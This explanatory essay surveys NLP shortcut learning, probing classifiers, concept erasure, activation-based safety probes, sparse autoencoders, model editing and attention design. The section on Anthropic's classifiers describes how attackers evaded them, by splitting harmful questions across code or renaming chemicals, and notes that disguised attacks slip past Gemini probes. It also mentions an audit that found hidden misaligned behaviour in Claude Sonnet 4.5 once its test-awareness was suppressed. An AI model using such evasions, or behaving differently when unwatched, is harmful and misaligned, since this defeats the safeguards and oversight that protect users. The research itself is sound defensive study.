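MNLI contains cues left by its annotators' habits, and models still use them when the rest of the sentence is damaged. Large models score close to 90% on MNLI, and their remaining errors are often on examples where the correct label is a matter of opinion, so the test looks solved. It is unknown how much the cues affect a strong model's answers to complete sentences, and an MNLI score can't measure this.

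Stray negation was still a problem for GPT-4, and larger versions of Llama 3.1 handled negation edits barely better than smaller ones. The most persistent weakness is that models learn accidental patterns from whatever data they train on next. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on stories that test whether a reader can track what each character believes. When the training stories contained shortcuts, the models did worse on other stories and the larger one lost its advantage. This happened whether they learned by imitating answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

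*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found the same fault in agents trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to search the web and when to run code. During training, the researchers added a meaningless tag to some factual questions, for which searching was useful. When they later added the tag to grade-school maths problems, the measured rate of unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 points. A coding tag on maths problems in training had almost no such effect on most factual questions. The agent had improved steadily at factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths, so it may pick up stray cues mainly from the tasks it is learning.

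## Did probing for linguistic knowledge improve any model?

A model that fails HANS may lack the grammar it needs, or may have it but not use it. Its answers alone can't show which. Many NLP researchers therefore trained probes on networks' activations to find out what the networks had learned, and some hoped the results would also show how to build better models.

### Looking for grammar in BERT

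To probe a trained network, researchers run it on sentences that linguists have labelled, for instance with each word's part of speech, and save the activations for each word. They then train a probe to predict the labels from these activations and test it on new sentences, keeping the network's weights fixed.

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) gave probes access to successively more of BERT's 24 layers and measured how much each added layer raised their scores. The probes could identify parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language systems performed these tasks in much the same order, with a separate program for each. Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the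 probes first classified "toronto" as a city, and changed this to a sports team only after identifying it as the target of "smoked".

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees, the diagrams that link each word to the word it depends on. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one step from "was", although five words stand between them. "Store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but four steps away in the tree. The probe learns a linear transformation B, which stretches and flattens the space of activations until distances between words match steps in the tree:

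‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations for two words, and d(i, j) is the number of steps between them. Joining the closest words produces a tree. For the larger BERT, which was given no trees during pretraining, 82.5% of the links matched the linguists' tree. Joining each word to the next gets 48.9%, and the same probe on a network with an untrained, random layer gets 59.8%.

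The last six words of the example, "the store was out of food", do not follow from the full sentence, but BERT nearly always labeled inferences of this kind as valid on HANS. Unless fine-tuning on MNLI had erased the syntax trees, BERT had information that could have prevented these mistakes and did not use it.

The probes may also have detected more than grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested them on grammatical sentences made of nonsense words. They did worse, which suggests that they had partly relied on word meanings, though in one comparison BERT still led a simple baseline by 20.4 points. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still described it as unclear whether such probes detect abstract syntax or cues like the distance between two words.

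### Readable, but by whom?

If the activations identify each word, a large enough probe can memorise that "cat" is a noun without using any other information from the network.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured such memorising with a control task, in which each word has a random label that stays the same in every sentence. "Cat" might always count as an adjective and "ran" as a preposition. The difference between a probe's scores on the real task and the control task is its selectivity:

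selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on ELMo, a pretrained language model slightly older than BERT. A small neural network probe labelled 97.3% of parts of speech correctly, but it also got 92.8% of the random labels right, so its selectivity was 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was almost as accurate at 97.2% but got only 71.2% of the random labels right, for a selectivity of 26.0. Someone who compared only part-of-speech accuracy would choose the neural network, even though its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

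Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which researchers had taken to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But the probe was more selective on the second layer, at 31.4. Its higher accuracy on the first layer may only reflect that words are easier to recognise there.

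The control has limits. Belinkov points out that it suits properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random labels, making it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe.

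Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a version of MNLI in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still predicted tense from one network's sentence representations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equal amount of ordinary MNLI data and 50% for guessing.

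Much of that information came from pretrained word representations that the networks started with. When the networks started from random ones instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was the same whether or not tense varied in the training data. In another experiment, on strings of letters, the task depended only on the first letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though networks with smaller representations kept less of this useless information. All these networks were older designs than BERT, but the results show that a probe can detect a property even when the network doesn't need it for its task.

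### Removing a property to see what breaks

A more direct test is to delete the property and see whether the network's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel and others, 2020) had introduced the same year.

The activations for a word can be pictured as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, in the case of the smaller BERT. A linear classifier that separates nouns from verbs finds a direction w along which the two groups differ. Projection flattens the space along that direction:

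x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

In two dimensions, let x = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1). Then w·x is 4 and w·w is 2, so the method subtracts (4/2)w = (2, 2) and leaves x′ = (1, −1). After the same step is applied to every word, all of them have a value of zero along w, and the classifier can no longer separate nouns from verbs. Another direction may still separate them, so the researchers train a new classifier and flatten again. They stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

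Elazar and colleagues then checked how well BERT could still predict words. Flattening a space does damage whatever the direction, so they compared each result with the removal of equally many random directions. Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of words right. (The score is high because the word itself was in the input.)

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
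|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start and end of phrases quite reliably, but removing that information from BERT did no harm when the model could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's pretraining, the removal lowered its accuracy by about a point. BERT might also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT depended on a property, though six is a small number for such a comparison.

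Parts of speech did matter, mostly for small grammatical words. When BERT had to predict a hidden word without information about broad parts of speech, its accuracy on words such as "the" and "a" fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, it predicted "rotate" where it had previously predicted "and".

The result for grammatical links is much weaker than it looks, because the method flattened 738 of the 768 dimensions to remove them, and flattening the same number at random did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the six experiments. In two of them, random removal this time did more damage than removing the property, so the method gave no evidence that BERT used that property.

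LEACE, a method Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, gave clearer answers. It relies on a mathematical result that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if every class has the same average activation. LEACE makes the averages equal in one step, while changing the activations as little as possible. To erase detailed parts of speech, it removed only 45 directions. Word prediction fell from 94% to 71%, whereas removing 45 random directions had almost no effect. So BERT does use parts of speech, but the first experiment greatly exaggerated how much it depends on them.

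Even researchers were slow to adopt better tools. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers published since 2024 that cited iterative nullspace projection without mentioning LEACE or the simpler alternative they tested.

### Few models were better for it

If probe scores tracked how well a model handles grammar, developers could at least use them to choose between models. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model and gave the models pairs of sentences, such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence ending in "donates". A model passed if it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

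None of the three probe scores predicted the overall test score, though the models' test scores differed so little that there was not much to predict. The more detailed results were no better. For three of four difficult kinds of sentence, Agarwal and colleagues compared whether a probe had found the crucial link, such as the one between "guests" and "donate", with whether the model got the pair right. In most models, the two agreed only 40% to 60% of the time. On one grammatical test, even a probe trained to recover word meanings predicted which models did well. The researchers concluded that anyone who wants to know how well a model handles grammar should test its behaviour.

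A 2021 study by Lovering and others, cited by Belinkov, offers some evidence on the other side. It measured how easily a property could be extracted, as well as how accurately, and found that models' predictions were more often consistent with properties that were easier to extract.

In his review, Belinkov writes that one might hope for probing to suggest ways of improving models, and that "there are few such successful examples". He names four:

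- Probing and other methods had suggested that lower layers deal with nearby words and higher layers with wider context. Cao and others therefore built a question-answering model whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately.
- Dalvi and others found redundant information in language models and used this to make reuse of the models on new tasks cheaper.
- Work on which layers of a speech recogniser contain information about sounds partly motivated Krishna and others to train the middle layers on phonetic labels.
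- Probing can guide the choice of a translation model.

The first two are gains in efficiency, and none of the four repairs a shortcut. A 2018 experiment, which Belinkov describes separately, came closer to doing so. Giulianelli and others trained a probe to read whether a subject was singular or plural, then used it to adjust a language model's activations as it ran. The model did better on examples designed to test subject-verb agreement, and its general performance hardly changed. Its behaviour did improve, but on the same weakness the probe was trained to detect.

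### Supplying the grammar directly

Other researchers built syntax into the network without probing it first. In *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling* (2018), Strubell, Verga and colleagues trained one component of a Transformer to attend from each word to the word it depends on. Their system labeled who did what to whom, and it beat the previous best by 2.5 F1 points on news and by more than 3.5 on unfamiliar kinds of text. When the systems used ELMo's pretrained representations, the lead shrank to about 1 point on news and 2 on unfamiliar text. These are comparisons with other systems, so syntax may not explain the whole difference, but the smaller lead with ELMo fits the view that pretraining already supplied some of the syntactic information the researchers had added.

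Kuncoro, Kong and colleagues (2020) tried adding syntax during pretraining in *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining for Bidirectional Encoders*. They trained BERT to imitate the word predictions of a language model that builds a parse tree as it goes, a kind of model that is hard to scale up. Errors fell by 2% to 21% on tasks whose answer is a structure, such as parsing. Results were mixed on GLUE, a standard collection of language understanding tests that includes MNLI.

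Glavaš and Vulić (2021) asked the question most directly in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?* They taught pretrained models to parse sentences, then fine-tuned them on language understanding tasks, including NLI. The parsing training had a very limited and inconsistent effect, both in English and in transfer to other languages.

Tests like MNLI are not ideal for detecting a benefit from parsing training, because matching words already works well on them. But results on HANS suggest another reason for the lack of benefit. When Tu and colleagues removed from MNLI's training data the few examples where high word overlap does not mean entailment, most of the pretrained models they tested did little better than guessing on HANS. The main problem seems to be that the fine-tuning data did little to reward the use of grammar, rather than that the models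 lacked grammatical knowledge, and training on parsing before fine-tuning does not change that.

### Erasing bias from word representations

Iterative nullspace projection had a practical use before it became a tool for analysis. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers, pick up social stereotypes from text. For example, "nurse" lies closer to "she", and "captain" closer to "he". An early fix was to find a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and remove it from words that should be neutral.

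Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this repair mostly hid the bias. They took the 500 words most biased towards each gender in the original embeddings and used a program to sort all 1,000 into two clusters after the repair. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the repair. "Nurse" no longer lay closer to "she" than to "he", but it still lay close to other stereotypically female words. The repair had passed a test based on the direction it removed, much as BiDAF had passed a test with distractors like those in its training data.

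Repeated projection addressed this problem by removing new directions until linear classifiers failed. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues also used it to make a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies treat men and women more equally. LEACE provably prevents linear classifiers from detecting the removed property. Neither method guarantees that non-linear classifiers will fail, so a neural network's later layers, which are non-linear, might still use the property. Elazar and colleagues saw a sign of this in BERT, where later layers could sometimes recover a property removed from an earlier one.

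*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) raises the further objection that a probe is likely to use features that merely correlate with a concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough. Removing the features the probe found can then leave some of the concept in place and destroy information the model needs.

### The method without the grammar

Researchers now train probes to read many things other than syntax from a model's activations, and some developers run such classifiers on deployed systems. Researchers also use the controls from syntax probing on these new subjects. Barez and colleagues include control tasks and selectivity in their 2026 review of interpretability for AI safety.

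*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took activations from points along a model's written reasoning and inserted them into another run. Some of these states let the model recover the right answer, and a probe had to identify which ones. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning.

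The researchers therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control by shuffling the labels among states from the same position. They scored the probes with real and shuffled labels on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This means the probes used information in the states beyond their position, though the control can't show whether the model uses it.

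## Has studying internal mechanisms improved systems in use?

Using classifiers to probe models for grammar rarely led to better models, but companies now monitor commercial chatbots with the same kind of classifier. These activation classifiers flag requests or answers that look harmful, using numbers the chatbot has already computed while processing the conversation. They are the clearest example of a method from the study of model internals being used in public products.

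### Classifiers that reuse a model's activations

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers were separate language models that did not examine Claude's internal workings. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, they increased the computation needed to run Claude by 23.7% and made it refuse another 0.38% of ordinary conversations. Attackers also found that they could get past the classifiers by scattering a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and having Claude reassemble it, or by having Claude call chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless on its own.

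In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two screens with one classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they trained a linear probe on the activations from all of Claude's layers. The probe needs little extra compute because Claude produces those activations anyway. In the paper's example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

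The training labels said only whether a whole exchange was harmful, but the probe has to judge an answer while Claude is still writing it. An answer that ends with instructions for a weapon may open with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would teach the probe to suspect such openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time and gave the error at each position t this weight:

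w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s))

Here z(t) is the averaged score at position t, and the sum runs over all positions s. Suppose a harmless opening scores −3 and a later passage scores 2. Their exponentials are about 0.05 and 7.39, so the later passage gets more than 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalizes confident false alarms the most.

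In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. The table compares it with earlier versions.

| System | Computing cost (first safeguard = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens for questions and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
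| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fairest measure of what the probe saved is the eightfold difference between the last two rows. The evidence on security is thinner, because attackers found only one serious vulnerability in the final system and two in the single classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured 0.073% for the older design themselves, so most of that improvement did not come from the probe. They measured the 0.05% in a December 2025 shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it.

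Google has gone further towards ordinary use by running probes on public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings shaped these probes. The main difficulty was long inputs. A simple probe averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful request surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of code hardly changes the average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues solved this by scoring every stretch of ten tokens and keeping the highest score.

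The table compares this probe with a simple probe and with two Gemini models prompted to spot attacks. In the overall error, a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Overall error | False alarms on ordinary short requests | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in long inputs | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
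| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.7% | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| Probe that keeps the highest stretch | 2.6% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Probe that averages | 6.2% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The better probe performed nearly as well as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When Flash handled the 8% of requests on which the probe was least confident, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty overlapped. Disguised attacks remained a serious problem, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

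Both teams collected labelled examples, trained classifiers on them, and compared designs by their error rates, without needing to know how a model represents a weapon or a cyberattack. Anthropic's probe worked best when it read every layer, so nobody had to find the right one. The fix for long inputs came from understanding a weakness of the probe, not of Gemini, and an automated search found a design that worked about equally well. By the standard of Barez and colleagues, then, neither safeguard is an application of mechanistic interpretability. Both do build on the earlier discovery that a very simple classifier can read many properties from a network's activations.

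Using activations does seem to have a benefit besides a lower price. On a collection of attacks, the scores of Anthropic's probe and a separate text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text classifier therefore caught more attacks than combining two text classifiers.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

A probe detects only the concepts its trainers chose to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, were supposed to find a model's concepts without anyone specifying them in advance. Researchers use another language model to suggest a label for each feature, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". They can then use the feature to detect the concept, or steer the original model by increasing the feature until the model mentions the bridge.

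Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this approach with simpler ones on two small Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. To test steering, they had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. They combined the ratings a, b and c with a harmonic mean:

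score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" forever.

Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. One of the best methods for detecting concepts was also one of the simplest. It takes the average activations on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

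The labels may partly explain the autoencoders' poor results. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure in *Steering LLMs?*, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, on the same test. But supervision removes much of the appeal of autoencoders, which was that nobody had to supply examples of a concept in advance.

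In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on a task closer to real use, detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Linear probes, a simple baseline, did better. The team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this result. Several of its members went on to build the probes for Gemini, after the comparison had shown them that linear probes worked well and needed little compute.

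Autoencoders had also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, the problem that began much of this research. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The features themselves are also in doubt. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations in ways that matter, but nobody has a correct list of a real model's features to check against.

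Nanda's team still thought autoencoders were useful for suggesting new hypotheses, and these results don't rule that out. A benchmark can't easily measure this use because its designers have to choose the concepts in advance.

### Editing a fact without finding it

Other researchers tried to use knowledge of internals to repair a model directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

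1. Give the model the text "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "The Space Needle", so that it loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the saved activations. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information about the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, restoring activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject had a surprisingly strong effect. Most of it came from feed-forward modules, the parts of a Transformer that process each token separately. Meng and colleagues therefore treated such a module as a memory. The subject produces a key k, and the module's weight matrix W returns a value Wk that describes the subject. Their editing method, ROME, changes the matrix so that it returns a new value v for that key:

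W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and limits how much an edit disturbs other memories. In the simplest case, C has no effect, the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), and W returns every key unchanged, so the stored value is also (1, 0). To replace it with (0, 1), the formula adds (−1, 1) to the first column of W. A second subject with the key (0, 1) still gets the value (0, 1), so its facts don't change. Real keys overlap, so real edits always disturb other memories to some degree.

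On a standard test, ROME made 99.8% of the requested changes, compared with 99.6% for ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. ROME had a clearer advantage on a harder set of false statements, where its edits carried over to reworded questions without spreading to similar subjects. Other methods did well on only one of the two.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the obvious explanation for ROME's success, that tracing had found the right place, on 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. ROME worked even though tracing pointed, for many of these facts, to layers outside the range that developers usually edited. Its average success was 99% at its usual layer and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

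The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing method to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing did predict success there, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

Treating the module as a memory was therefore useful because it produced a formula that works. Locating the individual fact added almost nothing, although the editing results had seemed to confirm both ideas. Orgad and colleagues count targeted repairs of this kind among the field's most actionable outcomes, but say they are not yet fully practical.

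### Why models attend to the first token

The best-documented path from an explanation of internals to the design of a released model began with an odd habit. In a Transformer, components called attention heads decide how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. A head gives every available token a score x and converts the scores into weights:

weight(i) = exp(x(i)) / Σ exp(x(j))

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so some tokens must receive attention even if none of the earlier ones is relevant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that much of this attention goes to the first few tokens of the text, whatever they are, and called them attention sinks. These tokens suit the role because every later token can attend to them.

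This explained a failure that had made long conversations impractical. To save memory, a developer can keep only the most recent part of a text available to the model, but models failed as soon as the first tokens were removed. Xiao and colleagues measured this on a book using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

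The repair, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens along with the most recent ones. With it, several existing models worked stably on texts of 4 million tokens without retraining, and ran up to 22.2 times faster than with the best workable alternative. The models still can't use the text dropped from between the first tokens and the recent ones.

Xiao and colleagues also trained small models with a special token at the start of every text to absorb the unneeded attention, and these models needed only that one token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a remedy built into the attention formula of two released models. Each head learns a number b, which adds a term to the denominator:

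weight(i) = exp(x(i)) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(x(j)))

Suppose two tokens each have a score of 0. Under the old formula, each gets a weight of 0.5. Under the new formula, if b is 3, each gets about 0.045, so the head can nearly ignore both. OpenAI compares the design to attention sinks and cites earlier work on them, which makes the influence unusually easy to trace. But the model card doesn't measure how much the change helped.

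*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides such a measurement for a different remedy. The researchers, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared over 30 designs. The best one multiplies the output of each attention head by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, so a head's output can be shut off when it isn't useful. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%. Adding at least as many parameters in other ways lowered perplexity only to 5.95. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and scores on a test with long texts rose by more than 10 points.

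However, Qiu and colleagues set out to study gates, which are much older than research on attention sinks. Knowing about sinks helped them explain what their best design did, and perhaps why it worked better on long texts, but did not lead them to try that design.

The original explanation was also incomplete. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks help a model by keeping it from mixing too much information between tokens. The remedy in gpt-oss may not have removed everything that sinks do. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out that the extra term lets a head ignore the text but can't add any content, and hypothesizes that gpt-oss still relies on very large activations at the first token for that purpose. StreamingLLM worked while these questions were still open because it depended only on correctly understanding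 what happens when the first tokens are removed.

### From induction heads to Mamba

The components that complete "ABABA" with "B" are known as induction heads. Orgad and colleagues write that they directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to attention. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba belongs to a family called state space models, which instead carry a summary h of fixed size and update it with each new token x:

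h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t)

In earlier models of this family, A and B were the same for every token, so the model could not retain information from one token and discard it from the next.

The influence of induction heads is clearest in H3, a forerunner of Mamba. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two artificial tasks from research on induction heads to study why state space models did worse than attention on language. In one, the model reads a random sequence containing a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Guessing would score 5%.

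Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing tokens from different places. They designed H3 to have both, and it scored 100% on the artificial test. It also did better than the two older models on ordinary web text, with a perplexity of 21.0 compared with 24.0 for the better of them, though a Transformer was slightly ahead at 20.6. Repairs aimed at HANS had often raised the score on HANS and little else, but this artificial test had isolated an ability that ordinary text also requires.

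Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, then made B and other parts of the update depend on the current token, so that the model can store information selectively. They say they built on intuition from two artificial tasks, the induction heads task and a variation on a 2016 copying test that had nothing to do with interpreting Transformers. The claim by Orgad and colleagues is thus broadly right, but "directly" fits H3 better than Mamba. Both designs drew more on what induction heads do than on the details of how they do it.

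Mamba is in use, usually alongside some attention. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a released model with 550 billion parameters that combines the two, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) continued the design in October. NVIDIA reports that Ultra produces text five times as fast as other leading open models with similar accuracy, though Mamba is only one of several features that make it fast. The benefit is mainly speed, and nothing in these comparisons suggests that a model with Mamba layers relies less on shortcuts.

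### Audits and training

Internal audits bear more directly on reliability than the Gemini probes, which do a job that a prompted model can also do using more compute. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested produced evidence of misaligned behaviour that the ordinary behavioural test had not. Orgad and colleagues list the audit among the field's most concrete and best validated results.

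An audit does not change the model, however. Findings about the model's internals would have to affect its training to change its behaviour for every user. Some research does this. Influence functions, for example, estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's predictions. Orgad and colleagues cite studies that used them to find mislabelled examples and dataset artifacts, and a 2025 robot-learning study that got the best results yet with a third of the original training data. They also cite a 2024 study that removed backdoors (hidden triggers that cause bad behaviour) by disturbing a model's internal representations during training.

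None of these research results describes how a company trained a released model. Orgad and colleagues write that alignment still relies on fine-tuning and choosing the data, rather than on interventions based on understanding the model.

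## Do these cases predict which alignment research will last?

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, face the choice that NLP researchers faced with HANS. Some faults will shrink as models improve, soon making repairs for them redundant, but work on faults that stay or get worse could last. NLP researchers mostly learned years later which faults were which. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to make a better guess now, by checking how closely scores on a safety test follow models' general ability.

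### Which faults scale is likely to fix

Their method has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary ability tests. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 tests, including WinoGrande. Rescale each test so that the average is 0 and the variance is 1.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the direction along which the models differ most. It gives each test a weight. A model's capabilities score is the weighted sum of its rescaled scores.
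3. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by their score on a safety test, and measure how well the two rankings agree.

If there are only two ability tests and their scores tend to rise together, each test gets a weight of about 0.71. A model that is one standard deviation above average on the first and half a standard deviation below on the second scores 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × (−0.5), or about 0.35. In the real data, the first component accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so a single score reflects most of the difference between them. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

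The third step uses Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models have the same order on both lists, except that the top two trade places. Then Σd² is 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%.

MT-Bench came close to that, at 78.7%. It consists of 80 conversations in which a language model grades the answers by criteria meant to match people's preferences, and researchers often used it to measure alignment. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Comparing the two figures slightly overstates how closely MT-Bench resembles an ability test, because a score combined from 12 tests is less noisy than any one of them, but MT-Bench clearly ranks models much as an ability test does.

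The table gives some of the other results. A higher score on each test means a safer model. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model past its safety rules.

| What the test rewards | Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Inferences written to fool older models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
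| Resisting jailbreaks that an AI refines | TAP | −42.8% |
| Not repeating the answer a user prefers | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | WMDP | −81.1% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The weapons figures almost follow from how the test is defined, since a model loses points for knowing more biology. The sycophancy figures are more worrying, because the test doesn't require more capable models to flatter people more.

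By 2024, then, ANLI ranked models much as any general test would. Ren and colleagues suspect that it measured something separate in earlier models. If so, a correlation calculated in 2019 might have been low, and someone relying on it would have expected the weakness to persist in larger models. To show that the method predicts anything, researchers would have to calculate correlations early and compare them with what later models do.

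A high correlation is still a good reason to expect scale to help. Models trained with more computing power are nearly always more capable (the rank correlation was 96.5% among base models), and developers keep adding more. Ren and colleagues cite Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* and advise safety researchers to leave such problems alone and work on those that will persist.

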